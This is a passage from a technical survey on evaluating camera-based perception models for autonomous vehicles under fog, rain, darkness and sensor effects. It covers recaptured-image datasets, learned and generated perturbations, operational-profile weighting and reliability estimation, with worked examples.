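| Training images | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, with cropping and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
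| The same, plus simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half captured photographs, with cropping and flipping | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half captured photographs, plus all software augmentation | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Training with software augmentation raised accuracy by about 6 points on software perturbations but did not improve it on real photographs. Training on captured photographs improved accuracy on real photographs but not on software perturbations. That gain may be smaller with another camera, since the training and test photographs were taken in the same room with the same screen and lens.

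In a separate comparison, a published ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% across the manual settings, 11 points above the standard version. This seems to contradict the table, but the gain may come from that network's pretraining on a larger set of images. The runs in the table applied augmentation only during fine-tuning on about a thousand images, so they don't show that software augmentation is useless against sensor effects in general.

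### From a screen to printed pictures

A screen gives off its own light, whereas a pedestrian at night is visible mostly by reflected light. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, but by up to 18 at some manual settings. The screen is also flat, so a wide aperture can't blur the background while keeping the foreground sharp. Nothing moves, so even a quarter-second exposure causes no motion blur. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may not capture how light falls on real objects, and suggest photographing objects or prints instead.

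Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, took the second option for ImageNet-ES-Diverse. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed each from 28 cm away. They used six lighting arrangements, which varied in brightness and direction, and the same camera settings as before, producing 192,000 photographs in total. The table compares the two datasets, again in per cent.

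| Model | Originals | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual average | Prints, automatic | Prints, manual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Mean of 12 models | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

Every model did much worse on photographs of prints than on photographs of the screen. Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting on the screen but clearly better on prints. Fast shutter speeds could give good images of the bright screen but poor ones of a print under the same lamps. A perturbation measured on one type of subject may therefore be wrong for another.

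T includes the camera's exposure control, which is missing from software that simply darkens a picture. The best single setting for all models and scenes gave an average accuracy of 58.3% on prints, compared with 34.2% under automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues also took all 27 manual photographs and kept the one on which the network was most confident. This gave 59.8% on prints and 85.6% on the screen, but taking 27 photographs requires 2.4 seconds, which is too long for a moving car.

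*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee et al., 2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP recognised 87.6% of the originals, but 49.0% of the screen photographs and 37.7% of the prints under automatic exposure. The best of several methods that adapt a model to each new image without labels reached 58.2% on the screen and 41.7% on prints. Altering the photographs' brightness, hue and saturation in software usually made these methods less accurate, while combining several real photographs taken with different settings raised accuracy to 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on prints.

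Im and colleagues show that brightening an underexposed photograph can't recover detail that the sensor never recorded. They conclude that digital perturbations can't fully reproduce the physical effects of sensor changes, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because software that starts from a good photograph might still imitate the loss of detail.

ImageNet-ES also exposed a weakness in methods that warn when an input is unfamiliar. ViM, one of the best at detecting new kinds of object, accepted many photographs that the classifier got wrong. An older method based on the classifier's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a car relies on such a method to detect a failing camera, the method needs testing on degraded images as well as unfamiliar objects.

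Recapture suits exposure and noise, which the camera produces whatever the subject. Each photograph also comes with its clean original, so the pairs can be used to train a learned perturbation. Recapture can't yet replace the physical models of fog or motion blur, because prints, like screens, have no depth or motion.

### Learning from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a generator g to turn a clean image x into a degraded version. The generator also receives a hidden code z, a list of numbers that determines how the image changes. For photographs of a room under different lamps, the code might come to represent the lamp's direction and brightness. The perturbation set of an image is everything that the generator can make from it with a bounded code:

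S(x) = { g(z, x) : size of z ≤ ε }

The size of z is its distance from the centre of the usual codes for that image, in units of their spread.

To train the generator, Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. An encoder network looks at both images in a pair, the clean x and the degraded x', and gives a normal distribution of codes that could describe the change.
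2. The program draws a code z from this distribution, and the generator uses it to produce a degraded image from x.
3. A third network, the prior, predicts a distribution of codes from the clean image alone.
4. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce

½ · ‖x' − g(z, x)‖² + KL(encoder ‖ prior)

The first term is the squared difference between the real degraded image and the generated one. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. Without it, the encoder could store the whole degraded image in the code, and random codes would produce nonsense. After training, the encoder is no longer needed. To perturb a new image, the engineer draws a code from the prior, discards it if it exceeds the bound, and otherwise gives it to the generator.

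Wong and Kolter propose two criteria for a good learned perturbation set. It should contain a close match for each real degraded image, so that a search for the worst case doesn't overlook real degradations. It should also give real degraded images a high probability under random sampling, so that the samples are useful for data augmentation. They prove that if training succeeds well enough, the set meets both criteria for the given pairs of clean and degraded images.

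A set containing every possible image would satisfy the first criterion, so that criterion alone doesn't test whether the other images in the set are realistic. The probability criterion helps because assigning probability to unrealistic images leaves less for real degradations. But it judges what is probable by the collected pairs. If a tenth of the pairs show dense fog, roughly a tenth of the draws will too, however rare dense fog is on the road. The method learns a q(s) along with T, and an engineer has to correct both.

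The experiments are now dated. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the method learned 12 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's software-generated perturbations at their highest severity. A classifier trained on samples from the learned set reached 90.5% accuracy on these perturbations and 89.6% on three held-out ones. Training directly on the perturbed images gave 87.7% and 85.0%, and ordinary training gave 67.0% and 68.1%. The learned set evidently helped the classifier generalise, but the perturbations it imitated were artificial.

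Wong and Kolter studied real degradation using photographs of a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. A segmentation model had to identify the material at each pixel. The last column gives its accuracy under the most harmful lighting a search found within the learned set at the largest bound.

| Training | Accuracy under real lighting | Accuracy under worst learned lighting |
|---|---|---|
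| One lighting angle | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Real photographs under all lightings | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random draws from the learned set | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Training on the real photographs worked better than training on the learned set when tested on ordinary images. Training on learned worst cases did better only when the test came from the same learned set, which gave it an advantage. An engineer with enough real pairs to train such a generator should first try using the pairs directly. The generator is more useful for applying the degradation to scenes that nobody has photographed in bad conditions.

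Pairs are also hard to collect outdoors. The squared difference compares pixels in the same position, so if a parked car leaves between the clear photograph and the foggy one, the method treats its disappearance as part of the fog. ACDC's matched frames have this problem throughout because they come from two separate drives. A fixed traffic camera avoids most of it because roads and buildings stay in place, and averaging many frames can remove passing vehicles.

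### Adding weather without pairs

Image translation requires only a set of clear images and a set of images with a perturbation such as fog. CycleGAN, an early and widely used method, trains one network to add fog and a second to distinguish the results from real foggy photographs. The first network learns to produce images that the second classifies as real. Another network removes the fog, and training requires the restored image to be close to the original, which makes the networks less likely to replace the street in the image with a different one.

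Diffusion models learn to produce images by removing noise in many small steps. To edit a photograph of a street, a model can follow an instruction such as "add heavy rain", either starting from a noisy copy of the photograph or taking the photograph as an extra input. Starting from a noisier copy lets the model add more convincing weather, but also lets it change the street more.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four such editing models with two rule-based software libraries. Each added fog, rain, snow and darkness to the same 40 clear images from ACDC. Three general-purpose AI models then judged whether each result looked like the intended condition and otherwise preserved the scene. They also judged real ACDC photographs, but only on whether the condition was convincing. The table shows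 the share of images they accepted. Alibaba's Qwen was the best editing model overall.

| Condition | Rule-based libraries | Qwen | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 62–64% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Rain | at most 19% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Snow | at most 19% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Night | 13–16% | 95.8% | 100% |

Rain and night require changes that simple software doesn't make, such as adding reflections to a wet road or light around street lamps. The rule-based fog is more competitive because fog mostly reduces contrast. However, these libraries aren't the best physical simulations, and the study didn't include fog calculated from depth.

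The scores also favor the editing models. Ruck and colleagues at the company Advai note that generated weather may be more obvious than real weather, and that a light shower can fail to convince a judge. One judge accepted 99% of the real photographs but only 44% of the edited ones across all methods, so it may have detected flaws that the others missed. The scores don't measure whether a pedestrian detector makes the same errors on generated and real rain.

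Some studies train a component on artificial weather and test it on real weather. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses a driving simulator to produce matched clear and adverse scenes, because such pairs are hard to find in real data. It combines the simulator with a diffusion model and a translation network, then applies the result to ACDC's real clear images. A segmentation model trained on the clear and generated images outperformed its pretrained version, reaching a mean intersection over union of 78.57% on ACDC's real adverse images.

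*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) tested detectors trained on synthetic weather, unchanged, on real conditions in K-Radar, a driving dataset. Averaged over six conditions including rain, fog and heavy snow, its detector scored 2.7 or 3.6 points higher than an earlier one, L4DR, depending on the training set-up. In both studies, something learned from artificial weather was useful in real weather. However, as with simulated lidar snow, a gain from training doesn't show that error rates in artificial and real weather match.

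Video also requires the weather to persist from frame to frame. *RealWeather* (2026) uses a driving world model, a network that generates driving video, to add effects such as raindrops on the windshield, moving wipers and splashes. Some competing methods distorted the scene less, but only by making smaller changes. A low distortion score is therefore weak evidence that a method works well, since an image with no weather added would score perfectly.

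### Reconstructing a scene

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network trained on many photographs of one place. For each point in space and viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, software follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it, giving less weight to points that lie behind dense material. A NeRF can therefore show the place from positions where nobody took a picture.

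Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, used this to imitate the sudden jolts that wind gives a drone and currents give an underwater vehicle. They reconstructed five underwater walls and five vehicles from about 300 to 530 images each, with roughly an hour and a half of training per scene. They then rendered each scene from the original camera positions and from shifted or tilted ones, and measured how much the outputs changed for four image classifiers and four vision components that pick out points for tracking position.

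Rendering the scene from the original camera positions provides a control. A component should give the same output on the real photograph and the rendered one, and any difference comes from the reconstruction. MobileNet, a small classifier, agreed least in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some of its inconsistency therefore appears before the camera moves, so a drone maker could not attribute all of it to wind.

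Weihl and colleagues partly avoid this error by comparing one rendered image with another. However, the reconstruction gets worse away from the original path and sometimes shows blurry patches, which they call "ghost walls". A large jolt therefore coincides with a poor reconstruction, and either could cause the failure. More photographs around the path would help separate the two causes.

A reconstruction also contains depth, so it could supply the distances that the fog equation requires. Its scale is arbitrary, though, so the engineer would have to measure something in the scene to convert the depths to metres. Each reconstruction covers only one place. The engineer can use it to thoroughly test a drone that inspects the same wall every month, but it gives little information about walls elsewhere.

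### Changes that make the label wrong

Generated weather is useful for testing only if the old labels remain correct. In the study by Ruck and colleagues, altered content was the sole reason for 66.7% of the rejections of Qwen's images and 74.0% of those of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. These were only about 3.5% and 10.5% of all judgements, because most images passed. Imgaug, one of the rule-based libraries, left the street unchanged, but judges rarely found its images realistic, and 97.5% of its rejections were for that reason alone.

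Even a few changed images can distort a test. If the editing model deletes 5% of pedestrians while their boxes remain in the labels, a detector that misses 20% of the remaining pedestrians appears to miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 24%

The model might also add a pedestrian, and the evaluation would then count a correct detection of that person as a false alarm. Deletion is particularly hard to recognise in fog. Real fog can make a pedestrian invisible, but the box is still right because the person is still there. In a generated image, an empty patch of fog might mean that the fog hides the person or that the model painted over them. The fog equation avoids this ambiguity because it keeps a known share of the pedestrian's contrast.

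Some translation models change content on purpose. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) converts images between real and simulated driving scenes. Its examples include new lane markings, a paved sidewalk that became a dirt road, and real trees that became simulated ones. These changes may suit a project that wants real and simulated images to look alike, but the output would need new labels before it could be used to test a lane detector. *WarpI2I* (2026) also reports inconsistent scene content in images from two earlier relighting methods.

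A person can compare a random sample of edited images with their originals. If none of 300 shows a change that affects the label, the true rate of such changes is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/300). The checker should look at distant pedestrians at full resolution, since a figure 10 pixels tall can vanish without making the picture look odd.

### Conditions missing from the data

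A generator can't learn a condition that its data doesn't contain. If dense fog appears in one of every 2,000 images from a fleet, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 61% chance of containing none. Severe weather can also be rarer in logs than in reality because people stay at home or a blinded camera shuts down.

Combining datasets fills some gaps. For example, ACDC has no images of blowing sand, but DAWN, a traffic image dataset used in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), includes them. However, a few dozen images of a condition from a single afternoon don't show how it varies at other times.

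Learned codes can interpolate between the conditions in the data, but the result may not exist in reality. Wong and Kolter show a smooth series from fog through defocus blur to pixelation. A halfway point between light and dense fog is probably realistic, but one between defocus and pixelation may not resemble the output of any camera. Codes beyond the bound are riskier still, because the training data contain no examples of heavier fog.

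Large editing models can generate a sandstorm on request because their training data includes pictures of sandstorms. Those pictures were taken with other cameras, and photographers tend to publish dramatic ones. The instruction "heavy rain" also does not correspond to a fixed rainfall rate. An engineer who needs fog with 100 m visibility can calculate it with the physical model, then use the learned model for effects that the equation omits, such as wet surfaces and halos around lamps.

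### Place and camera mistaken for weather

A model trained on two unpaired image collections learns every consistent difference between them. If the clear images come from German cities and the night images from Zurich, it may learn to add Swiss street furniture as well as darkness. If the foggy images contain fewer pedestrians, removing people makes the output look more like the foggy collection, so training may favor these deletions even though they ruin a test.

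Common scores don't reveal this mistake. *WarpI2I* measures how closely its translated images resemble real ones in the target weather or time of day, and reports consistent improvements. Its examples draw on Cityscapes, ACDC, Dark Zurich and BDD100K, which were recorded in different places with different cameras. This score can improve because the translation renders darkness more realistically or because it copies the target's camera colours or buildings.

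The same confusion affects measurements of error. A detector might miss 10% of pedestrians on clear roads in its home city, 18% on clear roads in another city and 30% in that second city's fog. The fog accounts for 12 points of the 20-point rise, so a perturbation tuned to reproduce the whole rise would be too severe.

Computer-generated scenes avoid the problem because everything except the weather can stay the same. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) renders identical scenes in clear and adverse weather to test detectors that look for drones in the sky. Every adverse condition lowered performance on average, mainly because the detectors missed drones rather than raised false alarms. The nearest equivalent with real data is to record both collections with the same cameras on the same routes, at similar hours and in similar traffic. A bus fleet that runs on a fixed timetable all year could supply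 such data cheaply.

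## How often, and how severely, should each perturbation occur?

An engineer with realistic images of fog, rain and night still has to decide how much weight to give each condition, and that decision can change which pedestrian detector looks better. Suppose each moment of driving belongs to exactly one of four conditions, and two detectors miss the following percentages of people in each.

| Condition | Model A misses | Model B misses | Share of driving |
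|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 3% | 70% |
| Rain | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| Night | 8% | 10% | 16% |
| Fog | 30% | 12% | 2% |

Equal weights favour B, which misses 8.25% on average against A's 11.5%. Weighting by the share of driving favours A, with 4.0% against 4.9%. The difference between the models under a profile p is

Σ p(s) · [e_A(s) − e_B(s)] = −0.70 − 0.24 − 0.32 + 0.36 = −0.90 points

with the terms in the order of the table. Each percentage point of driving that moves from clear to fog adds 0.28 points to A's average and 0.09 to B's, so it narrows the gap by 0.19. The ranking reverses after about 4.7 such moves, when fog makes up more than 6.7% of driving. To choose between these two models, the engineer only needs to know which side of 6.7% the true share lies on.

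### Estimating the operational profile

Each condition's share should be measured in the same unit as the error rate. If the error rate is the fraction of pedestrians missed, the share should be the fraction of pedestrians that the car meets in that condition, which may differ from the fraction of driving hours. For example, if it rains during 12% of driving hours and half as many people are out walking in the rain, 6.4% of encounters happen in rain.

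Weather stations record how often fog occurs, whether or not anyone is driving. To convert their records, the engineer combines them with the times at which the vehicles are on the road:

share of driving in fog = Σ (share of driving done in hour h) · (chance of fog in hour h)

Suppose fog occurs only between 4 and 8 in the morning and is present for 30% of those hours, or 5% of all hours in the year. A fleet that does 10% of its driving in those hours spends 3% of its driving time in fog, while a delivery fleet that does 40% of its driving in those hours spends 12%. If the extra fog replaces clear weather, the first fleet should choose model A and the second model B, although both operate in the same town.

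Fleet logs with times and GPS positions are better, because an engineer can match each entry to local weather and see which conditions occurred together. But some fleets save data only after hard braking or a driver's intervention, so their logs overstate how often difficult conditions occur. Logs from human drivers can also understate how often a robotaxi would encounter fog.

Sensor metadata can supply severities as well as frequencies. Exposure time and speed give the distance traveled during the exposure, which is needed to calculate motion blur. The camera's gain indicates how noisy the image is, and wiper speed roughly indicates how heavy the rain is. Nobody has to label images to collect these numbers.

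Crash records show how common a condition is among crashes, which can differ from how common it is in driving. If 2% of driving is in fog and crashes are four times as frequent there, fog accounts for 7.5% of crashes. Using 7.5% as the share of driving would wrongly reverse the choice between A and B. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) gives separate frequency estimates from US crash records and from a study that recorded ordinary drivers, and cautions that they measure different things. Its crash-record figure counts vehicles, so a crash between two vehicles of interest counts twice. For the recorded drivers, it counts crashes and calculates mileage from speed, then reweights the results because the volunteers differed from the national population.

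US crash reports for automated vehicles don't include the miles driven, so *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to take mileage from announcements by the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas up to December 2025. The paper left Miami out of its main analysis because no stable mileage figure was available there. Even a reliable total for a city doesn't show how many of the miles were driven in rain.

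Estimating how often a rare condition occurs requires a long record. If 2 of 100 sampled hours are foggy, the 95% interval for the share of fog runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%, which includes the 6.7% at which the ranking reverses. If 20 of 1,000 hours are foggy, the interval narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%. These calculations assume independent hours, but a single foggy morning can account for four foggy hours, so counting separate days of fog gives a more realistic interval.

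### From frequencies to test weights

The test set doesn't have to contain conditions in their real proportions. The engineer can measure the error in each condition separately and apply the weights afterwards. The uncertainty of the resulting average is

standard error = √[Σ p(s)² · e(s) · (1 − e(s)) / n(s)]

where n(s) is the number of pedestrians tested in condition s. Suppose the engineer has the budget to test model A on 1,000 pedestrians. In the proportions of real driving, only 20 of them would be in fog, and the fog error of 30% would have a standard error of about 10 points. Testing 250 in each condition reduces this to 2.9 points. The standard error of the overall average rises only from 0.60 to 0.70 points, a small price for a much better measurement in fog.

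*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) oversamples difficult conditions. It generates 1,600 driving scenarios using multipliers of 1.4 for adverse weather, 1.3 for urban roads, 1.25 for night, 1.2 for heavy traffic and 1.15 for low speeds. Before normalisation, these make a scenario with all five features about 3.1 times as likely as it is in real driving. If those features make driving harder, a raw failure rate over these scenarios would overstate the risk, so the engineer has to undo the multipliers before quoting an average.

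Leaving out a condition is riskier than reweighting it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns against cutting road tests based only on a correlation between failures and certain routes, since the routes may not cause the failures. It makes an exception for conditions in which the system is guaranteed to be inactive. For example, heavy snow needs no weight in the assessment of a driving function that always switches off in it, although the function's makers must still test that it switches off.

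### Conditions that occur together

Weather records often give the frequencies of fog and darkness separately. If fog is more common at night, multiplying the two underestimates how often driving happens in both. For example, if 4% of driving is in fog, 20% is at night, and three quarters of the foggy driving happens at night, then 3% of driving is in fog at night, but multiplying gives 0.8%.

| Situation | True share | Product of separate shares | Pedestrians missed |
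|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 79% | 76.8% | 3% |
| Clear night | 17% | 19.2% | 8% |
| Foggy day | 1% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Foggy night | 3% | 0.8% | 60% |

The true average error is 5.68%, but multiplying the shares gives an estimate of 4.80%. The gap is larger for foggy nights, which contribute 1.8 points to the true average but only 0.48 points to the estimate. A team using the 0.48 figure might well decide that foggy nights don't deserve much attention.

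For two conditions that are each either present or absent, the error in the average has a simple form:

true average − multiplied average = (true joint share − product of shares) · I

I is the interaction defined earlier for combined perturbations. In the example it is 60 − 15 − 8 + 3 = 40 points, and 0.022 × 40 = 0.88 points. Multiplying therefore gives the right average if the conditions occur independently or if their effects on the detector add up. It gives the wrong average when the conditions tend to coincide and their combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects.

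Assessors can estimate how often conditions occur together by counting the combinations directly or by using conditional frequencies. For example, the frequency of foggy night driving is the share of driving done at night multiplied by the share of night driving that is foggy. The scenario suite with the multipliers uses conditional frequencies for weather, with a separate distribution for each type of road.

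### Zhao and colleagues' reliability model

Four weather categories are a coarse description of what a camera sees. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply the same weighted average to thousands of small regions of the input space, which they call cells. A classifier's probability of misclassifying the next input is

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues call λᵢ the cell's "unastuteness", meaning its lack of robustness relative to the correct label. The method has four steps:

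1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have a single correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's probability from the collected data. A smooth bump placed on every data point, with the bumps added together, gives a density over the whole space.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the misclassifications. If a cell contains no data, the classifier's own majority answer serves as the correct label. If a cell contains conflicting labels, the method assumes that every answer there is wrong.
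4. Add up the products of probability and error. If the estimates have known variances, combine these into an upper bound on λ.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on two standard image datasets and three sets of points in a square, the first of which came from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility. The table shows error in per cent.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by profile |
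|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35 | 10.7 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

The profile raised the Siemens estimate by about two thirds because many points lie near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. On MNIST it cut the estimate to about a third. On CIFAR-10 the profile was nearly flat, so it made little difference.

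The low figures for the point sets are suspect. If the data come from the operational profile, as the method assumes, the ordinary test error is already a direct estimate of λ. For the sparse set, that error is nearly ten times the model's estimate. One likely cause is the rule for cells without data, which treats the classifier's majority answer as the correct label. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption wherever the classifier performs very badly.

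The published upper bounds also look too low. For the Siemens points, the paper reports a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%, but its formula, which takes the square root of the variance, gives about 0.88%. Either the bound is wrong or the variance column actually lists standard deviations.

Images have too many dimensions for this procedure. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in half would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided the compressed space into cells, and tested only the most probable ones. They tested 170,000 cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported speeds, testing the cells one at a time would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10. They suggest assigning an error of 100% to the untested cells as a cautious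 option. If the tested cells cover 99% of the profile, this adds one percentage point to λ, too much for a component that must fail less than 1% of the time.

The later and longer version of the work, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tests a random sample of regions around existing data points and weights each result by the region's estimated probability. This appears to count the profile twice, because common inputs already supply most of the data points. If two regions of equal size held 90% and 10% of the data, sampling and then weighting would give the second region only about 1% of the total weight instead of 10%.

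The same work applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects and a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training against adversarial attacks improved the estimated reliability of the underwater vehicle's detector. But it lowered average precision on the wheeled robot from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the team warns that a loss this large may reduce reliability.

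In both versions, the changes inside a cell are small and uniformly random, like faint noise, whereas fog moves an image far outside its cell. The model therefore defines p carefully, but its T represents few real degradations. The 2022 version acknowledges that the distribution inside a cell should ideally follow natural variation such as lighting.

### CUBICS and evidence for each situation

A method with larger categories, CUBICS, comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, high wind, night", and keep a separate tally of successes and failures for each. The tallies can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a vehicle without controlling anything. For a pedestrian detector, each person it should have found adds one success or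 one failure, and

estimated recall = (found + a · W) / (found + missed + W)

uncertainty = W / (found + missed + W)

The constant W acts like a small number of imaginary observations, here 2, and a is the recall assumed before any evidence, here 0.5. If the situation is uncertain, the vehicle splits the observation between the possible situations. A miss with an 80% probability of having occurred in rain adds 0.8 failures to the rain tally and 0.2 to the other.

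Herd and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector, trained on BDD100K, on that dataset's 10,000 validation images.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure of 65.3% doesn't show how poor the result is in fog. That result comes from only 22 people, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 44%. The interval may be too narrow, since several of the 22 may appear in the same image. The evidence is still strong enough to keep the car off foggy roads at dawn until someone collects more data.

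To get an overall estimate, CUBICS weights the recall in each situation by how often the situation occurs. In this experiment the result was 65.32%, the same as the pooled figure, but the stated uncertainty was 21 times larger because it included doubt about the frequencies and about poorly tested situations. The weights apparently came from the same images as the recalls, and weighting groups by their own sizes restores the pooled average. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well CUBICS predicts recall when the situations occur at different frequencies. If a car did 70% of its driving on clear days, 10% on rainy nights and 20% in fog at dawn or dusk, the three estimates in the table would imply a recall of about 56%.

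CUBICS calculates each situation's frequency by multiplying its beliefs about weather, wind, time of day and so on, which is valid only if these are independent. The foggy-night example above shows what can go wrong. The detector experiment probably doesn't test this assumption, because its result matches the pooled recall to four decimal places, and multiplied frequencies would be unlikely to do that. An engineer can avoid the problem by treating weather and time of day as one dimension with values such as "foggy night", but this requires more data because the frequency of every combination must be estimated. Ten dimensions with three values each make 59,049 situations, and Herd and colleagues concede that most situations in a realistic design domain would have little evidence.

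Mislabelled situations can also badly distort estimates. Herd and colleagues imitated a faulty weather classifier by moving some of the clear-day evidence into the foggy tally, and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. By their formula, moving 1% of the clear-day evidence, about 42 people, would raise the estimated recall in fog from 25% to 51%. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong figure would also look better supported. Changing the assumed starting recall from 0.1 to 0.9 has a much smaller effect, raising the estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3%.

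### Setting the severity

Each condition needs its own distribution of severity. Suppose that 60% of foggy driving has visibility of 500 m to 1 km, 30% has 200 to 500 m, and 10% has less than 200 m. If a detector misses 6%, 12% and 50% of pedestrians in these bands, its average miss rate in fog is 12.2%. Weighting the bands equally would give 22.7%. The design domain may also limit severity. If the car must stop when visibility drops below 200 m, the engineer removes the last band and rescales the other two to 67% and 33%, which lowers the average miss rate to 8%.

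Some researchers instead base the limit on human ability. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the component's either. They showed about 2,000 people online pictures for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each picture contained a car. For each of eight perturbations, they used 1,000 pairs of original and perturbed pictures, and five people judged every picture.

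They measured severity as visual change, which is 1 minus a standard score of how much visual information survives. It is 0 for a change that people can't see or that improves the picture, and close to 1 when almost no visual information is left. They grouped the pictures by visual change and used a statistical test to find where human accuracy falls below its level on the originals. They set a second limit where people start to change their answers, whether right or wrong.

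| Perturbation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |

People tolerated a great deal of blur and noise. ImageNet-C's settings for defocus, Gaussian noise and frost were below the human limits, but its brightness settings exceeded them. None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met their requirements with 95% confidence. Testing across the whole range that people tolerate also changed some rankings. Of seven models, the most accurate on the benchmark's JPEG images came fifth when ranked by loss of accuracy over that range.

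A limit based on human perception helps decide what to demand of a component, but it doesn't show how often each severity occurs. Hu and colleagues sampled the perturbation settings uniformly, and point out that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. Fog too thick for people to see through occurs on real roads, and a car has to detect that its view is blocked and slow down. The test should therefore include images of such fog, even if nobody expects the detector to find pedestrians in them.

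The limits also depend on the task and the images. On the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10, the accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A driver has more than a fifth of a second to look and sees things move, which should raise the limit. But a distant pedestrian is harder to recognise than a car that fills much of a photograph.

Another approach is to find the severity at which the component fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, increase the strength of a perturbation until the detector's answer first changes, and average that strength over 100 images. Across seven weather and lighting effects, the average was 71.9% of maximum strength for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, and about 43% for two YOLO models, which run faster. These percentages are settings in an image library, so they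 don't give a visibility at which a car should stop.

The average failure point can also hide early failures. Suppose one detector fails at 50% strength on every image, and another fails at 10% on half of the images and at 90% on the rest. Both average 50%. If fog in use never exceeds 30% strength, the first detector never fails, while the second fails on half of the images whenever the fog is stronger than 10%. An engineer who keeps the failure point of each image can combine them with the profile:

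estimated error = average over images of P(severity in use ≥ failure point)

This assumes that a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher strength. Pettersen and Zhu say it is unclear whether detectors behave this way, so they check the strengths one by one.

### Average or worst case

The weighted average is the natural score for predicting how many pedestrians a fleet will miss. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* defends probabilistic scoring, chiefly against tests that check only whether any adversarial example exists near an input. Almost every network has an adversarial example near some input, so such tests rarely separate good networks from bad ones. Some risk is also acceptable in every practical application, so it is enough to show that the failure rate is below the accepted level.

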